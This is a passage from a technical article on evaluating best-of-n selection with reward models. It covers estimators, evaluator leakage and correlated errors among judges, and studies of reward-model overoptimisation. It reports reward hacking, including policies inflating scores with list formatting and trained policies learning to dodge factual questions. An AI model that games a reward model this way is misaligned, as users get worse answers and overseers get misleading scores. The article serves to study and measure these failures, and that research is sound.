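and the estimate is the sum of the evaluator's grades multiplied by these shares. The result is right on average for every n up to M.

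With M = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs. The lowest-ranked response wins none of them, the next wins one, the third wins two and the top response wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose the evaluator's grades, in the same order, are 2, 5, 9 and 6 out of 10. A random response averages 5.5, best-of-2 averages 41/6 ≈ 6.8, best-of-3 averages 6.75 and best-of-4 gets 6. The four stored responses give the complete curve from n = 1 to n = 4, which peaks at n = 2 because the response the selector ranks highest is not the one the evaluator grades highest.

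The top response in a pool of M always gets a weight of n/M. If a researcher estimates best-of-16 from a pool of 32, one response's grade determines half the result for each prompt, and resampling subsets from the same pool can't reduce that uncertainty. Improving accuracy requires a larger pool or more prompts. Yang and colleagues stored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which is feasible only because a model did the grading.

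### When each prompt has only one grade

The pool estimator needs a grade for every response that could win. A company with a deployed product often has much less data, perhaps one response per prompt, with one piece of user feedback on it. It may also lack access to response probabilities. Schweisthal and colleagues designed an estimator called BoN-DR for this situation.

First they estimate the weight of the graded response. They sample M more responses to the prompt, which need scores from the selector but no grades, and count how many score below the graded one. If that number is L and there are no duplicates, the estimated weight is

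$$\hat w_n = n\,\binom{L}{n-1}\Big/\binom{M}{n-1}$$

For n = 2 and three extra responses, the weight is 2L/3, which equals 0, 2/3, 4/3 or 2 depending on where the graded response ranks. The four ranks are equally likely, so dividing each value by four gives back the weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Next, a model ĝ predicts the grades of all the responses, and the pool estimator turns these predictions into a predicted value for best-of-n, written v̂ₙ. The graded response then corrects the prediction:

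$$\hat V_n = \text{average over prompts of } \big[\hat v_n + \hat w_n\,(g - \hat g)\big]$$

This is the doubly robust estimator, and it suits this setting unusually well because the selection rule is known. The estimated weights are therefore correct on average, and so is the final estimate. Poor predictions make the final estimate noisier but don't bias it. The researcher has to finalize the selector and the prediction model before looking at the evaluation data.

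Schweisthal and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 24 possible responses. Sixteen ordinary responses have success rates of around 55% to 85%. The other eight succeed only 5% to 25% of the time, but the selector adds 0.65 to their scores, which puts two of them above every ordinary response. The reference policy produces these eight in just 4% of samples, so they rarely appear when n is small. With n = 256, at least one of the top two appears about 92% of the time and the selector picks it, and the average success rate drops by 0.388 from its starting value of about 0.68.

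The experiment compared BoN-DR with the predictions alone (plug-in) and with the weighted grades alone, using 4,096 graded responses in each of 300 repetitions. The prediction model scored the bad responses too high.

| n | Estimator | Absolute bias | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Plug-in | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Weighted | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
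| 8 | BoN-DR | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Plug-in | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Weighted | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | BoN-DR | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

At n = 256, the plug-in estimate misses nearly the entire loss because of its bias, and its tiny interval makes the wrong answer look certain. BoN-DR's estimates are correct on average, but its interval is 0.455 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too wide to settle most decisions.

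The more realistic test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with three small language models and two reward models as selectors. Each prompt had 512 stored responses, all of them graded, so the true value for the pool was known. Each repetition then revealed only one grade for each of 3,973 prompts. From n = 4 upwards, the plug-in intervals never contained the true value for any of the six combinations of language model and selector. BoN-DR's bias at n = 256 was at most 0.8 percentage points, but its intervals were 13 to 36 points wide and contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time.

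At that n, the plug-in estimate had a lower typical error (root mean squared error) than BoN-DR in all six combinations, because its bias of a few points added less error than BoN-DR's noise. The noise comes from the weights. By the n/2 rule, 3,973 graded responses are equivalent to about 31 at n = 256, and Schweisthal and colleagues measured an effective sample size of about 25. I would therefore trust BoN-DR for small and moderate n, and grade more of the pool before relying on it for n in the hundreds.

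### Choosing n without doing harm

A developer can't use the selector's score to choose n, because the winner's score rises with n whether or not the answers improve. With the older reward model, OASST, accuracy on GSM8K could peak and then fall while the score kept rising. Compared with a single sample, best-of-256 with OASST raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B but lowered it by 0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 for Qwen3.5-4B. With the newer Skywork reward model, accuracy rose by 23.7, 15.9 and 3.1 points for the same three language models, respectively.

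Choosing the n with the highest estimated value favours an n whose value was overestimated by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. For each candidate n, they estimate the improvement over a single sample and compute a lower confidence bound, set so that all the bounds hold at once 95% of the time. They choose the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chosen n has at least about a 95% chance of doing at least as well as a single sample.

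Qwen with the OASST selector is a hard case for the rule, since every n above 1 made the answers worse. Taking the highest BoN-DR estimate chose a harmful n in 73% of repetitions, and the cautious rule cut this to 14%. That is still well above 5%, which Schweisthal and colleagues attribute to intervals that are too narrow at large n. When they also allowed n = 512, the figure rose to 33%. The cautious rule also gives up some of the gain when selection works. For Gemma with the Skywork selector, it lowered the average gain from 22.9 points to 20.6. "Harm" here means lower accuracy across the test set, so even a harmless n can make the answers to some prompts worse.

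### Is best-of-n the best use of a reward model?

A different selection rule might do better with the same samples and scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, with the average true reward as the goal. They compare best-of-n with a better policy, the comparator, and let ε be the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses.

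Best-of-n can do worse than the comparator if n is too small, because the sample may contain no response as good as the comparator's. This loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If n is too large, best-of-n selects responses that the reward model overrates. The bound on this second loss grows as √n · ε, because the average squared weight is at most n, which limits the average error on selected responses to √n times ε.

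The best compromise between the two gives a loss of order ε^(2/3), but the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.01, the losses are 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for the best method, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems no choice of n closes this gap. Best-of-n matches the best rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the comparator raises no response's probability by more than a moderate factor over the reference policy. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time, a comparator that gives only the model's correct answers makes each of them ten times as likely.

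Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, weights each response by how far its score exceeds a threshold, and a separate setting caps the weights. This keeps the selector from favouring responses the reward model overrates more and more as samples are added. They tested it by drawing subsamples from 20,000 stored responses per prompt. For Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method left it roughly unchanged. With the strongest of the four reward models, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the new method 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they tuned its extra setting but kept n at 8,192.

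Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that average reward is the wrong goal for most open-ended tasks, because nobody observes a true numerical reward there, only which of two responses someone prefers. They instead use the win rate against the reference policy, and measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two of that policy's responses. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues' result depends on problems where rare responses have very high rewards, and rare responses hardly affect a win rate.

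The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the size of a success or failure matters. A dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each lose one comparison, so they count equally in a win rate. That seems acceptable for writing style but much less so for medical advice. The win-rate guarantee is also weak for ordinary reward models. Its error term is at least of order n times the misordering rate. Ignoring constants, this term reaches 1 by n = 5 for a model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly. Real performance may be much better than this worst case, but a developer would have to measure it.

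In both papers, best-of-n can get worse when n is too large. As a simple fix, Sriraman and Block suggest sampling many responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M by score, where M is now a constant. This limits the weights to about M however many responses the system samples. An evaluator can replay this rule from a stored pool as easily as best-of-n, but someone still has to choose M.

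### What breaks the match with deployment

All of this requires the stored responses to be independent samples from the model that will run. A pool from several models breaks this condition because each response is ranked against the whole mixture. Suppose half the responses come from a model that is right 80% of the time and half from one that is right 20% of the time. A perfect selector choosing between two random responses from this pool is right 75% of the time, 25 points better than a random choice. Best-of-2 with either model alone gains only 16 points, to 96% or 36%. A selector can also score well on the mixed pool just by recognising the stronger model's style, which doesn't help when every candidate comes from one model.

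Curated pairs cause a larger distortion. Many benchmarks pair a correct response with an incorrect one, and a selector might get 80% of such pairs right. But if the deployed model solves a problem 10% of the time, two independent samples are both wrong in 81% of cases and both right in 1%. Only the remaining 18% contain one correct and one incorrect response, so best-of-2 is right 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 15.4% of the time. Schweisthal and colleagues extend their estimator to preference pairs, but only when the two responses were sampled independently, so the extension doesn't cover pairs chosen for their contrast.

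Sampling settings matter because best-of-n depends on rare responses. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, makes rare responses rarer. If we treat each answer about the South African president as a single token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities before they are rescaled to sum to one. The cautious answer falls from 10% to 3.3%, and the chance that best-of-16 returns it falls from 81% to 42%, even though the model and the selector are unchanged. A new system prompt or a shorter length limit can have a similar effect.

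A pool of M responses can't give an unbiased estimate for n larger than M, because it contains no subset of that size. BoN-DR needs at least n − 1 responses besides the graded one. Drawing the same responses repeatedly to imitate a larger n doesn't help, since the result approaches the grade of the pool's top-scoring response. Extending the curve by eye is also risky. If the reward model overrates a kind of response that appears once in a hundred samples, accuracy may rise up to n = 16 but be falling by n = 64.

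## When the same reward model selects and scores

The easiest way to grade a response picked by best-of-n is to reuse the scores from the reward model that picked it, but these scores overstate the improvement. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and in the second case the same error also raises its grade.

Evaluator leakage occurs when the evaluator shares errors with the selector, which inflates the measured gain. Using one reward model in both roles is the extreme case, but a separate model can make many of the same errors.

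### Where shared errors come from

The usual channels, roughly from strongest to weakest, are:

- The selector and the evaluator are the same reward model, so they share every error.
- Two reward models learned from the same preference labels. If the annotators were too fond of long answers, both models overrate length, and both pick up the same accidental mislabellings.
- Two reward models grew out of one base model but learned from different labels. They share whatever the base model gets wrong, such as a false fact.
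- The evaluator is a judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade answers, and the same judge labelled or wrote the training data for the system under test.
- The test reuses prompts from training, so both models may have picked up the same quirks of those particular prompts.

The order is approximate, and many tests combine several channels. Two reward models from one laboratory often share a base model and labels.

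### How large the inflation is

Let q be the true quality of a response, s = q + e the selector's score, and t = q + f the evaluator's score, all measured from the average for the prompt. Suppose q, e and f are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the errors e and f are unrelated to quality. The selector then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which is realistic for a reward model.

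The selector's score has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality accounts for half of the variance in the score, so on average 1.25 of the winner's score is true gain and the other 1.25 is error.

The evaluator's average error on the winner depends on how its errors vary with the selector's:

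$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}\, s$$

If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.5/2 × 2.50 = 0.62, and the evaluator reports a gain of 1.87. An evaluator with unrelated errors reports 1.25, which is correct. The selector itself reports 2.50, twice the truth. In general,

$$\frac{\text{reported gain}}{\text{true gain}} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}$$

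The number of samples n doesn't appear in this ratio, so best-of-2 and best-of-512 scores are inflated by the same proportion as long as all the distributions are normal. If the selector makes rare but very large errors, the proportion can grow with n.

Best-of-16 wins 94% of self-judged comparisons with a fresh response, by the n/(n + 1) rule, however poor the selector is. The true win rate is about 83% in this example, and would be 50% if the selector scored at random. Self-judged win rates near 100%, which appear in work on personalised alignment, are therefore very weak evidence.

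A larger evaluation set doesn't correct the estimate, because averaging over more prompts doesn't remove the shared error. The selector's estimate of its own gain is about 2.50 ± 0.15 with 100 prompts and 2.50 ± 0.015 with 10,000, while the true gain is 1.25 in both cases.

Errors that are constant within a prompt cancel, because they leave the ranking unchanged and disappear when the researcher subtracts the pool's average score. The Bradley-Terry model leaves this constant undetermined, so Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to add a penalty that pulled the scores for each pair towards zero before they could combine several reward models by taking the median or the minimum. Leakage comes from errors that differ between responses to the same prompt, such as a bias towards lists or a confident tone. A correlation between two models' raw scores across many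 prompts is therefore weak evidence about leakage, since much of it may come from constants that cancel.

### Scoring the winner again

Some of a judge's error is random noise, because a language model that samples its verdicts can score the same response differently each time. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies this noise. Even if all the candidates are equally good, the highest observed score rises with the number of candidates, n, because selection favours responses that happened to score high.

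Shah and Li propose using separate scores for selection and evaluation. With three scores per response, the researcher picks a winner using two of them and grades it with the third, then rotates the roles and averages the three results. This gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's average score for a winner chosen with two scores. They prove that no estimator can do the same for a winner chosen with all three, unless the researcher obtains a fresh score for that winner.

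A fresh score from the same judge removes the inflation caused by noise but keeps the inflation caused by the judge's stable bias. If noise and stable bias each make up half of the error variance in the example, the errors in the old and fresh scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the fresh score is 1.87 instead of 2.50. The remaining 0.62 is the difference between the judge's score and the truth, which repeated rescoring by the same judge cannot reveal.

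### Reward models with the same pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used models that are small and old by current standards, but their experiment measured leakage between separate reward models unusually cleanly. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation pairs. On Reddit post summarisation, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

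They then let each model choose the best of n summaries and had the others score the choice. For the largest size, the average scores were:

| Model that scores the winner | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The selector | 0.673 | 1.309 | 2.449 | 2.881 |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning | 0.673 | 1.245 | 2.256 | 2.631 |
| Different pretraining | 0.673 | 1.159 | 2.023 | 2.349 |

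At n = 16, the gain was 1.35 when scored by models with different pretraining from the selector. It was 17% higher when scored by models that shared the selector's pretraining, and 32% higher, at 1.78, when scored by the selector itself. The selector's gap was 31% at n = 2 and 32% at n = 64, so it hardly changed with n, as the normal calculation predicts.

These percentages understate the leakage because all 25 models learned from the same labels, so even the last row of the table includes shared errors. If errors were as large as differences in quality, as in the example, the table would imply error correlations of about 0.78 with shared pretraining and 0.52 without it. The true gain at n = 16 would then be only about 0.89. This inference is rough, and the study can't check it directly because its results were graded by other models rather than people.

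Other results in the study suggest that the shared errors were substantial. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a dialogue model against a reward model, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% for three of the five reward models. Averaging all five in an ensemble had the same effect, because averaging can't remove an error that most of the members make. They also found more reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting a reward model's flaws) when they graded with PaLM-2, which had not seen the preference labels, than with a larger T5 model trained on them.

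### Preference leakage

Errors can also spread through training data. A developer often has a strong model write example answers, trains a smaller "student" model on them, and then uses the strong model or a related one to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where the data generator and the judge are the same model, where one descends from the other, and where both belong to the same family.

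In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction tuning because the tuning data might already have contained another model's output. The students then answered questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had written the training answers judged the students against each other. All of the judged text was new, but the same bias affects a stored pool that contains such students' answers.

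Write W(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives the student of model i against the student of model j, and W(i, i) for the win rate that the same student gets from its own teacher. The preference leakage score is the average, over both students, of

$$\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i}, \qquad A_i = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}$$

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two students are equally good and the judges equally biased, this means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 62% and the other judge gives that student 38%. Li and colleagues then varied the relationship for this pair:

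| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Reusing the prompts didn't increase leakage here. This fits with shared prompts ranking low in the list of channels, though these were training prompts, not test prompts. The form of the training data mattered more. The score fell to 5.2% when the strong models only labelled pairs of the student's own answers and Li and colleagues trained on those labels with DPO. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of synthetic data, with no safe threshold.

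The effect seems to come mostly from style. Judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic cues cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

GPT-4o and Llama were an exception. Their scores were −0.1% with the Mistral students and 1.7% with the Qwen students, even though each judge had generated its own student's training data. Every large score in the main experiment involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, so that each favours the other's student about as much as its own. The score can't detect this kind of bias because it compares the judges with each other rather than with people, so a low score doesn't prove that the judges are fair.

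The practical effect also varies. Li and colleagues treat three Vicuna models as students of GPT-4. AlpacaEval, with a version of GPT-4 as judge, ranked these models only 1.33 places higher on average than human voters did. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, tested whether a Claude judge's favouritism grew as the share of Claude-generated training data increased. None of its quality metrics showed the predicted change in both student models. This is evidence against a large effect in one application, but the study tested only whether bias grows with the share of such data, not whether any bias exists.

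### Judges from different companies make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence since 2025 suggests that using a judge from another company would not fully solve the problem, because models can make similar mistakes without shared ancestry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models had similar errors even across companies and architectures. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*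 (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable.

Panels of judges suffer from this too. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding any number of similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

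*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on preference pairs from RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across six leading models, the correlation between models from different companies was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's models. Mistakes in the benchmark's labels may explain part of this, since a wrong label makes every correct judge look mistaken at once. This matters most when judges rarely err. These correlations are between right-or-wrong verdicts, so they can't be used directly in the formula for inflated scores.

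A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language-model judges and two other vendors' "decision models", a separate kind of scorer. Agreement between judges is also a poor substitute for agreement with people. Gehrmann found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time on whether a source supported a summary, while human raters agreed 73% of the time.

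### How well the remedies work

The standard precaution is to keep a separate reward model for evaluation, as an advertising study covered later did. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, describe using different models for training and evaluation as typical practice. They checked their new metrics with two reward models, but both came from OpenAssistant and were built on the Pythia family, so the near-identical results add little evidence.

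Machine translation offers a better test of this precaution, because people have graded the selected translations. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations of each source text and used various automatic metrics to select among them. They compared the selected translations with those from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Selecting with MetricX-QE lowered its own error score from 1.16 to 0.35. The error score from MetricX, a close relative, also fell, from 1.58 to 0.90, and the XCOMET-XXL score, from a different family of neural metrics, rose from 82.3 to 84.4. But chrF, a simple measure of character overlap with a reference translation, fell from 57.2 to 49.3, and human raters found that selection with a single metric was no better overall than greedy decoding. Three neural metrics,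 two of which had no part in the selection, can therefore all show a gain over greedy decoding that human raters don't find. Selection may still have helped, since a random draw from the 128 samples might have been worse than greedy decoding.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, reached a similar conclusion and warned that a metric correlated with the one used for selection may be just as misleading. The pattern also held for language-model judges. Selecting with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the score from COMET, a translation metric. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) is more careful than most studies. It reserves one metric for selection, evaluates with five others, and adds human ratings for one language pair. But one of those five is XCOMET, and in Kovacs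 and colleagues' data, selecting with the same selection metric raised XCOMET's scores.

A weak evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the selector's can be better than a strong one that shares them. Suppose an evaluator's errors in the normal example have a standard deviation of 2, so that it ranks only 65% of random pairs correctly. If its errors are unrelated to the selector's, the measured gain still averages the correct 1.25, and roughly three times as many prompts make up for the extra noise. This works for average scores but not for win rates, which noise pulls towards 50%. Hossain and colleagues' small open-weight judges are similar, with 66% accuracy and an average error correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models. A researcher whose selector is a leading model might therefore learn more from a mediocre judge than from a rival company's best one, but would need to check that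 the correlation is also low on their own task.

When answers are verifiable, a program can score them without sharing the selector's stylistic preferences. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a reward model choose among up to 512 answers from Llama 3.2 3B. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when it chose among 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. If the reward model had also scored the answers, they would have appeared to improve steadily. However, programs can check only some tasks, and usually only the final answer. They can't assess whether an explanation was clear or advice was tactful.

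For everything else, the remaining option is human labels, and a modest number may be enough if the right responses are labelled. A researcher can have people grade a sample of the winners, estimate how far the automatic evaluator overrates them, and subtract the difference. The sample must consist of winners because, in the normal example, the evaluator with correlated errors overrates winners by 0.62 but is unbiased on randomly chosen responses, so calibrating on random responses would miss this bias. If human grades also have errors with a standard deviation of 1, grading 200 winners would estimate the bias to within about 0.2. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against ground truth for similar reasons. In a small test by Li and colleagues, calibration on held-out data cut a measure of favouritism from 17.8 to 7.3, while asking the judge to avoid bias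 left it slightly higher, at 18.3.

### Why ranking held-out human preferences is not circular

Ranking accuracy on human-labelled pairs also uses a reward model's scores, but it measures how often they agree with a person's choice of the better response. If the reward model overrates long answers and the person doesn't, the error lowers its accuracy. When the same reward model both selects the best of n responses and scores the result, that error would instead raise the reported gain.

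This protection depends on the labels being human and held out. Some preference datasets contain labels from a language model, and a high score on those may only mean that the reward model has copied the labeller. Training and test labels from the same annotators also share those annotators' habits. If the annotators reward confident answers without checking the facts, a reward model that learns to do the same will agree closely with their held-out labels. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the goal is to please these annotators or to give correct answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) adds that a single accuracy figure can hide a judge's biases. For example, three of the four judges it compares favoured longer responses.

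Accuracy on labelled pairs doesn't determine which response a reward model will rank highest in a large pool. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest summarisation reward models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out pairs, but two with different pretraining gave the top score to the same summary only 40% of the time with 16 candidates and 26% of the time with 64. Labelled pairs mostly test ordinary responses, while best-of-n selection returns responses with extreme scores, where models with similar accuracy on the pairs can differ the most.

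## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Measuring how optimisation affects the extreme responses missing from labelled pairs requires grading responses at every stage, which takes many human votes. Researchers therefore often use a large reward model's scores as the gold reward.

### The gold-reward design

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. A language model wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

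The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This fall is overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting model scores zero, α measures the early gain, and β measures how quickly the gain wears off. Each method has its own α and β, which vary with the size of the proxy.

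Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain falls to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. If the gold score peaked at best-of-19 (2 nats), best-of-8,100 (8 nats) would be no better than a single sample. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it at values up to 60,000. The formula still fit, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

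### Can reranking forecast training?

PPO needed far more divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did, both to improve the model and to overoptimise it. The divergence under best-of-n is only about log n, while under PPO without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A model can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as by switching synonyms, which adds divergence without affecting either score. A best-of-n curve plotted against divergence therefore predicts a training run poorly.

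Plotting the gold score against the proxy score works better. On these axes the curves for best-of-n and PPO looked similar, but PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, and it later reached a higher peak. So a stored pool with gold grades might give a developer a rough idea of how much real improvement to expect from a given rise in the proxy score. It can't do this for proxy scores higher than those in the pool, and training can produce much higher ones.

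Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report a newer comparison using small Qwen and Llama models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They measured the share of the proxy gain that was not matched by a gain in the gold reward, which is one minus the ratio of the gold gain to the proxy gain. Both proxies had 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | RL at 4 nats | RL after 600 steps |
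|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

A negative share means that the gold score rose more than the proxy score. Best-of-n correctly predicted that the Llama policies would end up with more unconfirmed reward than the Qwen policies, but it understated the final share by 15 to 32 percentage points. Even at the same divergence, the shares from the two methods differed by as much as 42 points. Four combinations are too few to establish how reliable the ordering is.

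The gap at the end of training isn't surprising, given how far the models had moved. After 600 steps the divergence was between 112 and 261 nats, and best-of-n would need about 10^49 samples to reach even the lower figure. The gold score didn't fall under best-of-256, and in these runs it mostly leveled off under reinforcement learning rather than collapsing.

Training also produced habits that best-of-n selection did not. When Wang and colleagues stripped the formatting from responses and rescored them, they found that formatting accounted for 35% of the unconfirmed reward for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but for none of it under best-of-n. Policies trained against the Llama proxy learned to avoid factual questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. The share of these questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for the Qwen policy and from 21% to 98%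 for the Llama policy. Reranking responses from the original models would have given a developer little reason to expect this.

### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Gao and colleagues show how gold and proxy scores diverge, but a developer choosing between reward models usually knows only how accurate each one is on labelled pairs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the result of optimisation.

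They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. They then optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, using either best-of-1,280 sampling or PPO without a divergence penalty.

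Their outcome measure is the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is a policy's average gold score, and π₀ is the starting model. The other two policies come from optimising against the proxy and against the gold model with identical settings. If optimising against the gold model raises the score by 2 points and optimising against the proxy raises it by 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. Dividing by the gain from optimising against the gold model separates the damage done by the proxy from the general limits of the optimiser.

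Accuracy predicted this ratio better for best-of-n than for PPO:

| Correlation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The Kendall figure is the easiest to interpret. Ignoring ties, it means that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO, compared with 50% by chance. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n optimising more locally and stably.

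The PPO figure depends on the settings. In a separate set of runs, the Kendall correlation was 0.40 without a divergence penalty and 0.55 with a moderate one. The second figure is much closer to the best-of-n result. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the 0.40 and the 0.47 in the table come from nominally the same setup. Still, developers normally use a penalty, so the main comparison may exaggerate the gap between PPO and best-of-n.

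### Does it help to test on the model's own responses?

RewardBench contains responses from many models, so the imperfect correlations might come from a mismatch between the test responses and those of the model being optimised. To check this, Wen and colleagues built new test sets, each with responses from a single model.

Using Llama-3's own responses did not consistently help. For best-of-n, the Spearman correlation was 0.64, the lowest of the four models tested, compared with 0.75 for the original RewardBench responses. For PPO, it was 0.65, the highest of the four, compared with 0.61 for the original responses, though differences of this size are close to the variation between samples. If mismatch were the main problem, best-of-n should have benefited most, because it selects from the same distribution that supplied the new test responses.

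This is evidence against a simple version of the mismatch explanation. But the test responses came from Llama-3 before optimisation, and PPO changes what the model writes, so a mismatch with the trained model's responses remains possible.

The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt by gold score and built pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response came from the middle and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the best pairs combined a response from near the top with one from the middle. They attribute the difference to PPO optimising harder, which gives errors among very good responses more effect. This seems plausible for PPO but less convincing for best-of-n, since best-of-1,280 also returns a response from the very top of the proxy's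 ranking.

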